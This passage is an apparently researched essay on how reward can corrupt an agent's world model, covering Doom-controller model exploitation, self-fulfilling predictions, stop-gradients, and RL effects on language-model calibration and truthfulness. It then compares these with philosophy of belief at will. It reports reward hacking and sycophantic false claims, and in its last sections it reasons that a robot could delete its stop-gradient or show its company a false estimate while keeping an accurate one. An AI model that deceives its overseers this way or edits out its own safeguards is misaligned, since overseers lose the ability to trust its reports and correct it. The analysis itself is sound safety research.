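Designers can remove the bias by collecting data in a way that ignores reward. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained neural models of two games, each on 10,000 rounds of random play. They acknowledge that this works only for simple tasks, because in harder ones an agent can't reach much of the world until it has learned to act well. For harder tasks, they recommend alternating between acting and retraining, with a bonus for visiting places where the model predicts badly.

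A bonus for prediction error would keep drawing the robot to the drawbridge after it had nothing left to learn there, because even a robot that knew the true figure of 80% would have an average loss of 0.50 nats per trip. Plan2Explore, an exploration method described in *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026), avoids this by training several models and rewarding the agent for going where their predictions disagree. Once all the models predict 80%, the bonus disappears, even though the bridge is still unpredictable.

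Exploration can also be too dangerous. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, points out that exploring on the road means failing. Its method instead creates failures offline for an expert to annotate, then refits the model on the states the planner reaches.

### Plans that depend on the model's mistakes

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return, so it tends to pick plans whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose there are ten plans, each with a true return of 5, and each prediction is equally likely to be 4 or 6. The predictions are right on average, but about 99.9% of the time at least one of them is 6. The planner then picks a plan with a predicted return of 6 and gets 5. Researchers call this model exploitation.

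Ha and Schmidhuber gave an early demonstration with a task from the shooting game Doom, in which the agent has to dodge fireballs. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. They first trained a world model to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent was about to die, then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside that model. In early experiments, the controller discovered movements that stopped the imagined monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, though these tricks don't work in the real game.

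To make the model harder to exploit, Ha and Schmidhuber raised its temperature, a setting that makes its predictions more random. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
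| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210, so the controllers that did best in the model did slightly worse than random play in the real environment. At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the imagined monsters never fire whatever the agent does, so the controller has nothing to learn and the result is not a clean example of exploitation. The gap at 1.00 is smaller but is probably due more to the controller searching for weaknesses in the model.

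The search for reward didn't change the model's parameters in this experiment. The model already had errors, and the controller learned to exploit the ones that raised its reward inside the model. Such an agent acts on a false belief, but its pursuit of reward didn't produce that belief. A return gradient can create errors even in a model that was accurate to begin with. If the agent keeps training its model on real games, the prediction loss penalises an exploited error as soon as the plan fails, but a return gradient would keep reintroducing the error.

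*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows how hard exploitation is to rule out. Let $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $J_{\hat{\mathcal T}}(\pi)$ its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)>J_{\mathcal T}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat{\mathcal T}}(\pi')>J_{\hat{\mathcal T}}(\pi).$$

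If the bridge is down on 60% of trips but the model estimates 75%, the model ranks the bridge above the ring road even though the ring road is better. The paper proves that with a large enough set of policies, such a pair exists for every model that doesn't rank all the policies correctly, except in trivial cases where every policy has the same value. A properly value-equivalent model that covered every policy would pass this test however badly it predicted the scenery. Restricting the agent to a short list of policies may not help.

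The theorem doesn't show that a planner will find the misranked pair of policies, or that the mistake will lose much reward, since the two might be almost equally good. The paper therefore also defines a relaxed version of exploitation and derives a planning horizon short enough to prevent it.

### Uncertainty as a warning signal

Another remedy is to keep the planner away from regions where the model is likely to be wrong. Designers can identify these regions by estimating epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and not from randomness in the world. They often estimate it from disagreement among several models. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) recommends cutting off an imagined trajectory when this uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and argues that the uncertainty is a good guide to the model's errors if the model has enough capacity.

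*RENEW* (2026) uses uncertainty to choose where to repair a model. In simulated mazes, it started with models trained on only 500 transitions each, then retrained them on 1,600 preference labels, which are comparative judgements that don't require new demonstrations. Concentrating the labels where uncertainty was high reduced prediction error and uncertainty more effectively than ordinary retraining.

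But a model's uncertainty can be a poor guide to danger. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot crossing a ten-metre square with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones, which it detected by lidar, a laser rangefinder. At each step a planner compared 50 sequences of ten actions and chose the one with the lowest cost,

$$C(\tau)=d_{\text{goal}}(\tau)+\lambda\,\mathcal R(\tau),$$

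where $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the remaining distance to the goal, $\mathcal R$ is a measure of risk and $\lambda$ is its weight. Wang kept the model and planner the same and changed only the measure of risk. The table gives the percentage of 200 runs that ended in a collision.

| Measure of risk | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among models | 26 | 30 | 34 |
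| Classifier trained on past collisions | 26 | 16 | 14 |
| Predicted time to collision | 26 | 12 | 11 |
| Smallest lidar distance | 26 | 4 | 1 |

Penalising uncertainty made the robot less safe. The models disagreed where training data was sparse or the lidar readings were ambiguous, while collisions happened at the edges of obstacles. The correlation between disagreement and collisions was only about 0.1. The penalty steered the robot toward predictable places, which in narrow corridors were often closer to obstacles.

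The success of the lidar measure is less surprising, since a collision is by definition a distance of zero. Wang also limits the conclusion to settings where the robot sees only part of the state and a small change in position can sharply raise the cost. When the robot sees the full state and costs change smoothly, uncertainty penalties work more as intended.

These results are compatible with the case for cutting off uncertain trajectories. Disagreement among models can show that a prediction is unreliable, which helps against exploitation, but the outcome may be a crash even when the prediction is reliable.

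### Predictions that make themselves true

When people act on a model's predictions, the model can also end up with false beliefs, or with accurate beliefs about a world its predictions have changed. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes imagines a model that learns to predict share prices while people secretly read its predictions. When it predicts a rise, they decide the share is undervalued and buy it, which pushes the price up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing, because they dislike betting against shares. Predictions of a rise therefore tend to come true, while predictions of a fall often fail. Training on prediction error alone gradually makes the model stop predicting falls.

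Reward enters through the people, who buy because they want a profit. Their reaction changes the data, and the data change the model.

Byrnes suggests three ways to prevent this. People can wait to use the model until its training has ended for good. They can read its predictions but never act on them in a way that affects its future data. Or they can include what they have read in the model's input, so that it can learn that their purchases caused the rise. An agent with its own planner usually meets the last condition, because its world model receives the planned action as an input. The danger is greatest when somebody outside the system acts on its predictions.

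Byrnes also cites Demski's parable of the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary prediction machine, as an example of how a predictor could learn to manipulate the world. This can happen without any plan. Suppose someone often asks such a machine what they will do next, and tends to do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the regularity, and its next predictions reinforce it.

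Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023), analyse what a stop-gradient can and can't do about this. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that a price will rise, and $f(p)$ the real probability once people have reacted to the prediction. The prediction is a fixed point if $p=f(p)$, which means that it is still correct after people have acted on it. For a squared-error loss, the expected loss is

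$$\left(p-f(p)\right)^2+f(p)\left(1-f(p)\right).$$

The first term measures how wrong the prediction is, and the second how unpredictable the outcome is. With a stop-gradient around $f(p)$, the gradient is

$$2\left(p-f(p)\right),$$

which is zero only at a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson prove the corresponding result for any loss that is lowest when the predictor reports its true probability.

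Suppose that $f(p)=0.3+0.5p$, so a more confident prediction attracts more buyers. With the stop-gradient, training settles at $p=0.6$, which is correct, and the expected loss is 0.24. Without it, training could also reduce the loss by making the outcome more predictable. The loss would then be lowest at $p=1$, where it is 0.20 even though the prediction is too high (the real probability is 0.8).

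The stop-gradient does not determine which fixed point training reaches. Suppose instead that people buy only when $p$ is above 0.5, and that the price rises 80% of the time when they buy and 30% of the time when they don't. Then 0.8 and 0.3 are both fixed points. A model that starts at 0.6 ends at 0.8, and one that starts at 0.4 ends at 0.3. Both predictions are accurate, but they have very different consequences for investors and the company.

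Treutlein and Hudson still prefer predictors with a stop-gradient, because these predictors report what they believe and don't optimise their choice of fixed point. But they warn that such a predictor might influence events to find a fixed point, and they say the safest predictions are about things it can't affect. The stop-gradient's protection also depends on the training algorithm. A policy-gradient method such as Reinforce would treat the accuracy score as a reward and credit the prediction with everything that followed from it, including its effect on buyers. In the example with one fixed point, that would push $p$ toward 1 again.

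### When knowledge and policy share the same weights

Most language models have no separate world model to protect from the reward gradient. Pretraining teaches a single network to predict text, and the network acquires factual knowledge in the process. Reinforcement learning then changes the same network so that its answers earn more reward. Any effect on what the model treats as true might show up in its calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy.

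In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0. They grouped the model's answers by stated confidence and measured the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Error on the training task | Error on six other tasks |
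|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier giving the confidence | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 |

On the training task, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, which brought it closer to the model's already high confidence. On the other tasks, accuracy hardly changed and calibration got worse. The reward did not depend on stated confidence, so the worse calibration must have been a side effect of training for correct answers.

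The separate classifier was a second language model, trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right. It helped considerably, though running two large models is expensive. The calibration reward did slightly better with one. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$c-(q-c)^2.$$

If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states confidence $q$, the expected reward is $p^2-(q-p)^2$. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating $q = p$. A well-chosen reward can therefore improve the shared network's calibration, which is encouraging for anyone who can't separate knowledge from policy.

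*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also found that rewarding only correctness left models the most overconfident, with similar trends in three small models. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that such training raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average confidence on mathematics problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only cases where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. But the ordinary calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy improved. Both measures fell when the model stated its confidence in words.

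The disagreement comes partly from what these numbers measure. The figures that show rising confidence measure how likely the model is to produce its answer. Ma and colleagues point out that training for correctness can reach its maximum when the model always gives the same correct response. This makes the model's behaviour more decisive, but doesn't necessarily make it more certain of the facts. Similarly, the delivery robot may take the ring road every time while giving the bridge a 67% chance of being down.

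Ma and colleagues also prove that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident but tends to be more confident in correct answers. To address this, they have the model write its answer before its confidence, and mask the gradients so that the accuracy reward applies only to the answer and the calibration reward only to the confidence. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the calibration error was 0.128 and accuracy was 60.8%, compared with 0.258 and 57.3% without the separation. The gradients are not fully isolated, because both rewards still update the same network.

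A separate classifier helped less in their experiments, with a calibration error of 0.271. It was a small network whose only input was statistics about the generated text, while Damani and colleagues used a full language model. A separate module can therefore help, but it must contain enough knowledge to evaluate the answers.

Reward can also change a model's statements more than its beliefs. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a small language model acting as a shopping assistant before and after training it to satisfy users. When the assistant had no information about a feature the user wanted, the share of answers claiming the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the assistant knew the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers,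 and these changed much less. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. This estimate is imperfect because the multiple-choice answers come from the same trained network.

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that models produced more motivated reasoning as reinforcement learning continued. The models argued toward conclusions that training had favoured instead of weighing the reasons fairly. Howe and Carroll had frozen the original weights and trained a small set of additional ones. Freezing a model's existing knowledge is therefore not enough to keep reward from shaping its beliefs if new weights can change how it uses that knowledge.

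*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning mainly changed a small number of critical words in the model's reasoning and left its overall output distribution much as it was. This makes it less likely that such training rewrites large parts of the model's factual knowledge, though a small change can still matter if it affects the words that state a conclusion.

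### What developers choose to keep

Developers try many architectures, loss weights and other settings, and usually keep those whose agents score well. This lets reward shape the world model even when no reward gradient reaches it. In Ha and Schmidhuber's model, for example, a temperature of 1.00 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, but the controller trained at 1.15 scored higher in the real game. A developer who chooses 1.15 for its higher score gets a model that makes the game more random than the data suggest.

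This kind of selection usually depends on real return, so it doesn't favour errors merely because they make the future look better. In the Doom task, it favoured a model that made survival harder. But it can keep any error that improves performance, and it doesn't select against errors that don't affect performance.

Selecting among learning algorithms can also undo the effect of a stop-gradient. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of an automated search that ranks learning algorithms by total prediction loss during an episode. In the share-price example with one fixed point, an algorithm with the stop-gradient has an expected loss of 0.24, and one that exploits its influence on buyers has a loss of 0.20. The search would rank the second higher, although accurate prediction is the only goal of both the search and the algorithms.

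Demski's *Partial Agency* raises a more general version of this worry. A selection process meant to reward improvement through only some channels may not detect improvement through the others, and so may be unable to stop a competitor from using them. Demski tentatively answers that learning tends to produce restricted optimisation by default, because it relies on repeated short episodes with feedback after each one. This is less reassuring when developers judge a system by its results over a long period, since influence that improves results slowly then counts in its favour.

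The obvious remedy is to choose among world models by their accuracy on fixed records, before any agent uses them. Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing between saved copies of their Predictor by the results of using them, for the same purpose. But accuracy can be a poor guide to performance, as Lambert and colleagues found. In Wang's experiment, three models whose prediction errors differed by a factor of two supported equally good planning. A developer who gives up selection by return may have little other evidence of which model will make the better agent.

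Wang recommends using outcomes in a more limited way, by checking a proposed measure of risk against recorded collisions before giving it to the planner. This check selects measures that predict collisions accurately and doesn't directly favour those that lead to a high return.

Selection also carries much less information than gradient training. Choosing the best of 1,000 variants conveys at most about ten bits, far too few to set millions of parameters individually. But some design choices, such as whether to keep a stop-gradient, need only one bit, so a single comparison of scores can be enough to get the stop-gradient removed.

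## Whether gradient isolation does the work of involuntarism

A designer can remove a stop-gradient that lowers an agent's score, but people can't remove whatever keeps them from believing what would benefit them. How similar the two barriers are depends on why people can't believe at will, which philosophers dispute.

### Why people might be unable to believe at will

Williams argued in *Problems of the Self* (1973) that people can't believe at will because of what belief is. Most people can't blush at will either, but that is only a fact about human bodies, and someone who could do it would still be blushing. Belief aims at truth, and to believe something is to take it to be true. If a woman could acquire beliefs at will, she could acquire one whether or not it was true, and she would know this. But she couldn't, in full awareness, treat a state as her view of how things are while knowing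 that she had produced it regardless of how things are. Williams assumed that anyone with this ability would know she had it, and he asked how she could know this if she had to believe of every successful use that it had never happened.

He also argued from perception. People normally come to believe that it is raining because it is raining and their senses are working. If a person could produce a state at will, it would have no regular connection with their surroundings, so it wouldn't be a belief about those surroundings.

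Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?* (1990), shared Williams's conclusion but rejected both of his arguments. He imagined a community, the Credamites, who can occasionally will themselves to believe something and then forget doing so. If a Credamite later learns where a belief came from, he usually loses it and remembers having willed it. Every Credamite therefore knows that he sometimes believes at will, though he can never identify a current belief as an example. The ability works only for claims that already have some evidence in their favour, and paid volunteers who tried to adopt beliefs deeply at odds with their other views always failed.

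Bennett also objected that Williams's arguments rule out too much. Williams accepted that a hypnotist could give someone a belief without evidence, but such a belief is no more connected to the truth than one acquired at will. Bennett agreed that beliefs about the world must usually come from the senses, but saw no reason why all of them must.

*Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2*, a 2011 seminar handout, restates Williams's argument to avoid these objections. The crucial premise is that people who know they can believe at will must be able to know, on some particular occasion, that they acquired a belief that way and still hold it on the same basis. No Credamite can know this. But the premise is open to doubt, since people know that they forget things without being able to name anything they have currently forgotten. The handout replies that forgetting, unlike believing at will, isn't supposed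 to be an action.

Bennett admitted that his own explanation failed too. He took a belief to be a disposition to act in certain ways. A disposition can't change unless something beneath it changes, just as a glass can't become less fragile while its structure stays the same. Bennett hoped to conclude that people can acquire a belief only by setting out to change something else. But his friends pointed out that an arm can't rise without rising in some specific way, so the same reasoning would prove that nobody can simply raise an arm.

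Alston's argument is psychological. He thought that people who consider an offer like his, of $500,000,000 to believe something, will find that they have no more direct control over their beliefs than over their gastric juices. When the evidence is unclear and people seem to choose a belief, he thought they were usually resolving to act as if it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sharon Ryan's reply that being unable to respond to a bribe doesn't prove a lack of control. She couldn't bring herself to run over a mother and child for a million dollars, yet she drives past them freely.

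*Why Can't We Just Believe What We Want?* (2025) gives a more recent, psychological explanation of why people can't believe at will. Believing and imagining use the same concepts and much of the same brain activity, so the mind has to infer which of the two it is doing. One clue is how easily a thought comes. Inventing an unlikely state of affairs takes effort, which suggests imagination, and people can't directly control the process that draws this inference. Trying harder to believe something therefore makes it feel less certain. Ease can also mislead. In a 2015 experiment by Fazio and colleagues, reading that a sari is a short pleated skirt worn by Scots tended to make people more confident of it later, even if they could correctly name the kilt in a test.

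Roeber (2019), in *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, argues that people can believe at will when the evidence supports believing and withholding judgement equally, as it might at some moment while a blurred road sign comes into focus. Vermaire (2022), in *In Search of Doxastic Involuntarism*, doubts that any version of involuntarism is both true and important. He imagines a pill that changes a person's standards so that weak evidence looks convincing. Someone who takes the pill in order to hold a comforting belief acquires that belief intentionally. An involuntarist could reply that the standards must stay fixed, but Vermaire thinks involuntarism would then put no meaningful limit on what people can do.

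### Direct and indirect control

None of these philosophers discusses gradient isolation. The comparisons with machines below apply their arguments to a new case, and the philosophers might not accept the results.

Most involuntarists deny only that people have direct control over belief. Alston distinguished direct control from three weaker kinds of influence. In the table, the human examples follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the delivery robot's column extends the classification to machines. As before, $q$ is the robot's estimate of how often the drawbridge is down.

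| Kind of influence | In a person | In the delivery robot | Does isolation from the return gradient block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Believing something just by deciding to | The return gradient raises $q$ | Yes |
| Immediate control through another act | Opening a book to learn the first word on page 3 | Driving to the bridge to look | No |
| Long-range control | Choosing sources and company over months in order to be convinced | Visiting the bridge only at hours when it is usually down | No |
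| Unintended influence | Changing political views after spending time with relatives | Abandoning the bridge after a few unlucky trips | No |

The two barriers match well here because each blocks one direct path and leaves open the indirect ones, including the choice of evidence. In *Belief, Agency, and the Spontaneity of Consciousness*, Li (2026) uses "doxastic ballistic theory" for the view that people exercise agency only in the acts that lead to a belief, not in the belief itself. An isolated agent fits that description because its policy determines where it goes and the prediction loss determines what the model learns there.

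People may have another safeguard against misusing the indirect paths. Odoj (2025) argues that people are responsible for their beliefs because they can deceive themselves but can also monitor and control their own thinking. A person who reads only one newspaper may notice this and buy another. Gradient isolation has no such check, so it would not help the robot that abandoned the bridge too soon.

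Beliefs that make themselves true are a hard case for involuntarists. In an example the Encyclopedia describes, Andrew Reisner imagines a perfect mind-reading machine that displays a number based on Alice's prediction $n$ of that number. If $n$ is at least 0, the machine displays $n/2+1$, and otherwise it displays $n/2-1$. Only predictions of 2 and −2 come true. Reisner argues that Alice could switch between them and have knowledge either way. If someone paid her for a display of 2, she could apparently choose to believe it will show 2 for the money, without believing anything false.

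A machine trained with a stop-gradient around the displayed number would also settle on one of these answers, depending on its first guess, as in the share-price example. Reward could not directly influence which answer it reached, because the return gradient cannot reach the prediction. In this unusual case, isolation restricts a machine more than human psychology seems to restrict Alice.

### Wishing and deciding

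Believing at will is something a person does. But when the return gradient raises $q$, the training program changes a number without the robot having considered whether to believe that the bridge is down.

Bennett imagines a similar case, in which a person's brain is wired so that wanting to believe something for a reward immediately causes the belief. He accepts that this is conceptually possible but denies that the belief would be voluntary. He argues from the example of someone who wishes that their arm would go up just because they want it to, without their raising it. If the wish came true, the desire would have caused the arm to move, but the person wouldn't have raised it.

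The return gradient is more like this wiring than like the Credamites' ability. A model trained on it would show something closer to wishful thinking than to belief at will, and involuntarism doesn't rule out wishful thinking. *Why Can't We Just Believe What We Want?* points out that people's desire to protect their self-image or social identity affects how they weigh evidence, although they never decide to let it. Isolation is stricter than involuntarism in this respect, because it blocks the gradient's influence whether or not anything like a decision occurs.

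Williams's argument from perception applies more directly to machines. He imagined a machine that gathers information, draws inferences and prints its conclusions. He called its internal states B-states and thought they fell short of belief because the machine couldn't assert anything insincerely. But he held that even a B-state needs a regular connection with the environment. A model trained on the return gradient alone would lack this connection, since $q$ would rise to 1 however often the bridge was up.

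A mixture of signals gives a less clear result. In the lottery example, adding expected return to the log-likelihood with a weight of 0.05 raised the estimated chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.31. For any true chance $p$, the estimate is

$$q=\frac{-1+\sqrt{1+8p}}{2}.$$

True chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 give estimates of about 0.17, 0.31 and 0.70. The estimate is too high unless $p$ is 0 or 1, but it still rises and falls with the true chance. This supports Bennett's milder requirement, since it shows that a state can depend partly on reward and still be connected closely enough with the world to function as a belief. Williams's argument therefore excludes only the extreme case, and designers also have to worry about a moderately biased model that still works.

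On Williams's view, people who removed the barrier to believing at will would be left with something other than beliefs. Deleting a stop-gradient doesn't have a comparable effect, because the planner still uses $q$, whatever a philosopher calls it, and the robot still drives to a raised bridge. *Why Can’t We Just Believe What We Want?* similarly argues that even if the definition of belief ruled out believing at will, we would still need a mechanism to explain why nobody can produce a state that works like a belief just by intending to.

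If people can't believe at will for psychological reasons, the human barrier is much more like gradient isolation, because it too comes from how a system is built, though no designer chose it. Dreamer uses the same world model for real and imagined sequences, just as people use the same concepts to believe and imagine. But Dreamer's training program has a record of which sequences are real and trains the world model only on those. People have to tell the real from the imagined using clues such as ease of thought, and they can get it wrong.

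### Attention or bribery

A value-equivalent model learns from gradients that make its reward predictions more accurate, so reward still has a large influence on it even when it is isolated from the return gradient. That influence could amount to attending to what matters, which involuntarists can accept, or to believing for practical reasons, which they say people can't do. The sources don't apply this distinction to value equivalence, but their arguments suggest a case for each reading.

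The case for attention starts with John Locke, who denied that people can usually believe at will but allowed that they can choose what to attend to and what evidence to gather. Williams adds that belief aims at truth, but this doesn't require anyone to believe every truth. A robot that ignores the colour of the boats therefore hasn't made a mistake about it.

A bribe provides a useful test. Suppose the lottery's prize doubles from 10 to 20 while the chance of winning stays at 0.2, and the model knows the size of the prize. Under value matching, the update to the estimate changes from

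$$100(0.2-q)\quad\text{to}\quad 400(0.2-q).$$

The larger prize makes the correction four times as strong, but training still stops at 0.2. With no prize, there would be no correction. Reward acts as attention should, changing how strongly the model is corrected but not the value at which training stops.

Under the mixed objective, the larger prize changes the answer. The estimate now settles where

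$$\frac{0.2}{q}-\frac{0.8}{1-q}+1=0,$$

which simplifies to $q^2=0.2$. The estimate rises from 0.31 to about 0.45, although the ticket is no more likely to win. A bribe would have this effect on someone who could believe for money.

The case for practical reasons starts from the false predictions a value-equivalent model can make. The model that always predicts state C is wrong, not just incomplete, because C never happens. Pamela Hieronymi, as the Encyclopedia explains, distinguishes reasons that bear on whether a claim is true from reasons that bear on whether the belief would be good to have. Nothing in the environment supports the prediction of C. Training leaves it uncorrected because it gives the right value, so the model seems to hold a false claim for the practical reason that it does no harm to the agent's purposes.

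Bennett's account of belief strengthens this argument. He describes a belief as a disposition that combines with a person's desires and other beliefs to produce action. Someone who knows what an action leads to can use that knowledge whatever their desires are. But the prediction of C is useful for only one desire, since it gives the wrong value once the reward moves from A to B.

However, C may not be a claim about the next state. If the latent state means only "a situation worth 3", the model has a narrow but true belief. This reading is reasonable while the planner uses only the values. It stops being reasonable when a person or another program reads the prediction as a forecast of what will happen.

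Attention is therefore the better comparison for the training signal, which does not favor good outcomes. But people normally form true beliefs about what they attend to, whereas value-equivalent training guarantees, at best, that the values are correct.

### Whether an agent would keep the barrier

People can't yet change their standards of evidence as easily as they could with Vermaire's hypothetical pills. For an agent that could edit its own program, deleting a stop-gradient might be easy. Demski raised this worry about his protected epistemic layer, which a self-designing agent might not choose to reproduce.

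Williams's distinction between two motives helps to show which agents would keep it. A man whose son has probably drowned may want to believe that his son is alive. If what he really wants is for his son to be alive, going to a hypnotist to acquire that belief makes no sense, because hypnosis can't affect whether the boy drowned. If he only wants relief from his misery, hypnosis could work, though Williams considers the plan deeply irrational.

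The same distinction applies to the delivery robot. Suppose its estimate $q$ is accurate at 0.6, and it is considering whether to delete the stop-gradient and train $q$ on predicted return alone. It can foresee that $q$ would rise to 1 and that it would then always take the bridge. If its goal is to deliver parcels on time, it judges this plan with its current, accurate model. The bridge would earn 5.4 on average and the ring road earns 6.56, so deleting the stop-gradient would lower its average return by 1.16 per trip. If its goal is a high predicted return, it deletes the stop-gradient, because it would then predict a return of 9 instead of 6.56.

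This instrumental case for accuracy fails when the reward depends on the belief itself. Vermaire uses an example from Susanna Rinard in which miners are trapped in a cave, and an eccentric billionaire will rescue them only if they believe that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. A miner who refused because the belief didn't meet his standards of evidence would exasperate his companions. If he could change those standards, they would ask why he cared about keeping them.

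Suppose, similarly, that the company pays a bonus of 2 per trip to any robot whose estimate for the bridge is above 0.9. A robot that raised its estimate to a false value above 0.9 would take the bridge and earn an average of 5.4 + 2 = 7.4 per trip, more than it earns now. An agent that cared only about real reward and reasoned accurately would therefore delete the barrier.

It could do even better by showing the company a false estimate and keeping an accurate one for choosing routes. It would then take the ring road and still collect the bonus, for a total of 8.56. Williams thought his simple machine lacked this gap between assertion and belief. The robot needs a false belief only if the company inspects the estimate it uses to choose routes. Designers can therefore remove one reason to delete the barrier by rewarding a model's beliefs only for accuracy.

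False beliefs can also benefit an agent by changing what it does. An athlete may perform better if she is sure of winning, and optimism can lead a robot to try a bridge that it has wrongly abandoned. But the robot doesn't need a false estimate to do this, because it can try the bridge as an experiment without changing $q$. Alston distinguished this kind of acting-as-if from belief. The athlete may not have this option if her confidence has to be real to help her.

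Even a useful false belief may be hard to hold without changing other beliefs. Williams points out that the father would have to get rid of every other belief that implied his son was dead, and then of any belief that might lead back to those. He thought this might destroy a person's whole sense of reality. A predictive model could have a similar problem. If the robot set $q$ to 1, that estimate would conflict with its predictions about barges, traffic queues and camera images of the raised bridge. A value-equivalent model may contain few of these related predictions, so a false estimate would probably cause fewer conflicts.

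The decision could also be hard to reverse. Once the return gradient had replaced the prediction loss and $q$ had reached 1, the robot would use its new model to evaluate any proposal to restore the barrier. Under that model, accurate training would confirm that the bridge is always down, so the robot would estimate no gain from switching back.
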